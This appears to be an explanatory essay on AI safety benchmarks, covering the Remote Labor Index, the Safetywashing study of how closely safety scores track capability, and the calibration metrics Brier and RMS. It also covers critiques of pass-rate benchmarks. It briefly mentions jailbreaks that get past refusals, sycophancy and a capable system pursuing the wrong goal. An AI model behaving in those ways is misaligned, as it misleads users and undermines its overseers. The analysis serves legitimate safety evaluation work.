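The benchmark also relies on people to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety guide warns that human judging is expensive and may mean the designers have not worked out exactly what good performance is. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed checklists, but an agent's work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. They also thought automated systems could not yet do the grading. Three people judged each result, spending an average of 11.4 minutes each, so grading one agent on all 240 projects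 would take about 137 person-hours.

The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, and two judges who each accepted 3% of the work at random would agree about 94% of the time. Agreement is a better test of the judges now that an agent can pass four projects in ten. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as agents' work became more complex.

The best agent completed six projects and the worst completed two, so the automation rate can't rank the agents well. Mazeika and colleagues also asked judges which of two agents had come closer to finishing a project, and converted the answers into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. With the human freelancers' rating set at 1,000, the agents ranged from 411 to 509, and newer models generally rated higher. ImageNet-A's accuracy score gives no partial credit for near misses, which is one reason the ordinary networks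 of 2019 scored almost the same on it.

### Prizes for new benchmarks

The Center also tried to get other researchers to build benchmarks by offering up to $500,000 in prizes for AI safety benchmark ideas through its SafeBench program. Rewarding ideas fits the view in its guide that the hard part is finding an idea that can turn a vague concern into a score, while collecting the data is mostly routine. The prizes also fit the argument in the Pragmatic AI Safety posts that metrics draw researchers to new problems.

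Prize money can fund a benchmark without getting researchers to use it. The Center for AI Safety tells designers to learn how people in a field work before building a test for them, and warns that most ideas will not be good enough. A competition is probably a better way to follow this advice than having one organization design every test, because it brings in people who already know different fields.

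### Safety scores that rise with general ability

The vision research had shown that a robustness score can improve simply because a classifier has become more accurate. ResNet-50's mean Corruption Error was much lower than AlexNet's, although its relative score was slightly worse. Taori and colleagues had criticized researchers for calling such improvements robustness.

In the Pragmatic AI Safety posts, Hendrycks and Woodside warned about capabilities externalities, the side effects of safety research that make AI more capable in general. If more capable systems are also more dangerous, research that improves both safety and general ability may lead to dangerous systems sooner. Companies already have strong reasons to improve general ability, so Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety researchers to work on what would not improve by itself. Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika made a similar argument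 in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022).

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested many safety benchmarks for this problem. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in general ability as an improvement in safety. Hendrycks contributed the idea for the paper and made the major decisions about its framing.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, including MMLU and MATH. They rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a test with widely spread scores would not dominate. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the test scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is the model's capabilities score:

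$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

Here B_ij is the rescaled score of model i on test j, and w_j is the weight of that test. The combined score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 sets of scores and ranged from −7.56 for a very small model to 4.85 for the best one.

Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capabilities score and by their score on a safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer. The capabilities correlation is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. When there are no ties, it is

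$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where n is the number of models and d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks. If five models have the same order in both rankings except that the third and fourth change places, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 90%. A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and −100% means that the order is reversed.

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the general ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For vision models, they measured general ability by ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

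| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Classifying photographs that fooled ResNet-50 | 97.9% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Judging sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving good answers in a conversation | 78.7% |
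| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| PGD attack on ImageNet | Classifying pictures that an attacker has altered | −41.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

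About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general ability. Ren and colleagues also compared safety scores with the computation used to train each model and found similar results. They recommended that designers of new safety benchmarks report the correlation with general ability, and that developers not present higher scores on closely correlated benchmarks as progress on safety.

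ImageNet-A and ETHICS, both Hendrycks's own work, have two of the highest correlations with general ability in the table. Ren and colleagues thought that ImageNet-A and ANLI, both built from examples that fooled earlier models, might once have measured something distinct but no longer did. Tests in which an attacker responds to the model being tested correlated less with general ability.

### Calibration and the choice of score

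Ren and colleagues also tested calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Hendrycks and Gimpel had warned in 2016 that softmax probabilities could be badly calibrated.

The two usual scores led to very different conclusions. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and the correct answers. For a model's confidence in its top answer, it splits into two parts:

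$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(a(C)-C)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[a(C)(1-a(C))\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

C is the model's confidence, and a(C) is its accuracy at that confidence. The root mean squared (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the first part alone. The second part shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, even if its confidence is no better calibrated.

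A badly calibrated model can have a better Brier score than a perfectly calibrated one. Suppose one model is right 70% of the time and always 70% confident. Its calibration term is zero and its refinement term is 0.21, for a Brier score of 0.21. Another is right 95% of the time but always 80% confident. Its calibration term is 0.0225 and its refinement term is 0.0475, for a score of 0.07, and lower is better.

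The Brier score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5% for chat models on MMLU and 98.5% for vision models on ImageNet. For RMS calibration error, the correlations were 20.1% and 15.2%. Researchers can still use the Brier score to compare ways of calibrating one model, but it is a poor way to compare the calibration of different models.

The result for RMS calibration error is less consistent than these figures suggest. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, its correlation with accuracy was 47.9% for chat models, above the paper's limit for a low correlation. The Brier score's correlation on PIQA was still much higher, at 99.2%.

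### The link back to ImageNet-C

In *Safetywashing*, Hendrycks and his colleagues drew one of their few direct links between the early vision work and the Center's later strategy. Ren and colleagues wrote that early research on corruption robustness had proposed metrics that controlled for general ability, and cited the 2019 ImageNet-C paper. They didn't name the metric, but they almost certainly meant the relative Corruption Error, which subtracts a classifier's error on clean pictures from its error on corrupted ones. They wrote that later researchers drifted toward tests whose scores correlated more strongly with general capabilities, and cited OpenAI's CLIP paper as an example.

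Ren and colleagues wanted benchmark designers to build controls into the score itself, as RMS calibration error does, because they concluded that instructions to researchers aren't enough. A rule to compare methods on the same model, for example, works while few people care about the score. Once a benchmark becomes popular, developers have a strong reason to raise their score with a bigger model.

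The history of ImageNet-C supports their account, since recent model developers report the ordinary mean Corruption Error. But removing general ability from a score can make a method look better than it is. Adversarial training looked best on ImageNet-R by such a measure even though it caused more errors, so someone choosing a classifier would need the total number of errors as well as the adjusted score.

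Ren and colleagues also cited AugMix and *The Many Faces of Robustness* as research that improved robustness without necessarily improving general ability. Researchers can therefore still use a benchmark whose scores mostly track general ability to identify a useful method, if they test the method on a fixed model.

### What the correlations can't settle

ImageNet-A's correlation of 97.9% depends on the 63 models in the comparison, which range from small networks to very strong ones. The correlation mostly shows that much better classifiers also do better on ImageNet-A. It doesn't rule out large differences between equally accurate models. For example, OpenAI's zero-shot CLIP matched a ResNet-101 on ImageNet but beat it by more than 70 points on ImageNet-A. Only one of the 63 models was a CLIP model, and one exception hardly affects a correlation across that many models.

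The negative correlation for the PGD attack came from a different set of models, all adversarially trained. Many were copies of the same network trained to withstand attacks of different strengths. Training against stronger attacks usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures, which could produce a negative correlation by itself. The figure therefore doesn't show what would happen if developers simply made vision models larger.

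With 26 chat models, a correlation near 20% is also imprecise, with a 95% range of about −20% to 55% by the usual approximation. The real uncertainty is probably greater because many models belong to the same families. A correlation of 82% has a range of roughly 64% to 92%, so the high figures are much more precise than the low ones.

Ren and colleagues acknowledged that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Random scores would have a correlation near zero. WMDP's correlation is strongly negative because it tests hazardous knowledge and counts wrong answers as safer, so it ranks models in nearly the reverse order of a general knowledge test. It can still be useful for checking whether a method has removed dangerous knowledge from a particular model.

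Ren and colleagues went further and called alignment theory, which reasons from possible future dangers to research problems, a "counterproductive paradigm" for guiding research on machine learning safety. Their data show that MT-Bench and similar tests of user preferences mostly measure general ability, but this doesn't establish that alignment theory is counterproductive. A theorist could accept the finding and reply that those tests miss the failures that matter, such as a capable system pursuing the wrong goal. Ren and colleagues noted that if such failures will persist in more capable systems, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

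### Objections to safety benchmarks

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with methods from safety engineering. It found that 170 of them (81%) tested only known risks with prepared examples. Another 33 searched for new forms of familiar risks, such as new ways to get around a model's safeguards.

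They put only five benchmarks in the category for problems that researchers understand well in other fields but seldom include in safety tests. Their examples include distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection, the subjects of Hendrycks's early work. By this count, most safety benchmarks do not test the problems studied in the vision research, though that research may have influenced their design.

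Yu and colleagues also objected that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on the share of answers that passed or failed, and cited HarmBench, which the Center helped create, as an example. A pass rate counts a mildly offensive answer and useful instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 gave a principled reason for their levels.

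A pass rate also ignores how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues proposed multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. These requests made up 0.05% and 5.93% of a collection of real conversations. By their formula, about one query in 90,000 would get past the model's refusals in the first category and about one in 110 in the second. (Their table gives a lower figure for sexual content that doesn't match the formula.)

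The same objection applies to ImageNet-C's equal weights for fog, noise and other corruptions. The real frequencies of requests to language models are uncertain too, because people who want to misuse a model may change their requests once they learn what works.

The Center for AI Safety could reply that a benchmark for comparing research methods doesn't have to estimate the total risk of using a model. A simple score on a known problem lets many groups see whether their methods are improving. Ren and colleagues wrote that benchmarks serve two purposes, setting up a competition between developers and providing information for policy. Yu and colleagues' objections are much stronger when a company or government uses a benchmark to decide whether a model is safe to release. That decision also needs open-ended testing, because no fixed set of questions can cover risks nobody has thought of.

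Some people worried about AI risk object to the Center's work on tests like Humanity's Last Exam for a different reason. Benchmarks have long helped researchers make AI more capable, and a famous exam gives companies another score to compete over. This objection is close to Hendrycks and Woodside's own warning about capabilities externalities. Defenders reply that governments and the public need to know what AI systems can do, especially when those abilities could be dangerous.

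The Remote Labor Index limits one part of this problem by keeping 230 of its 240 projects private, so developers can't train directly on most of the test. They can still train models on similar work and use the published scores to see what helps.
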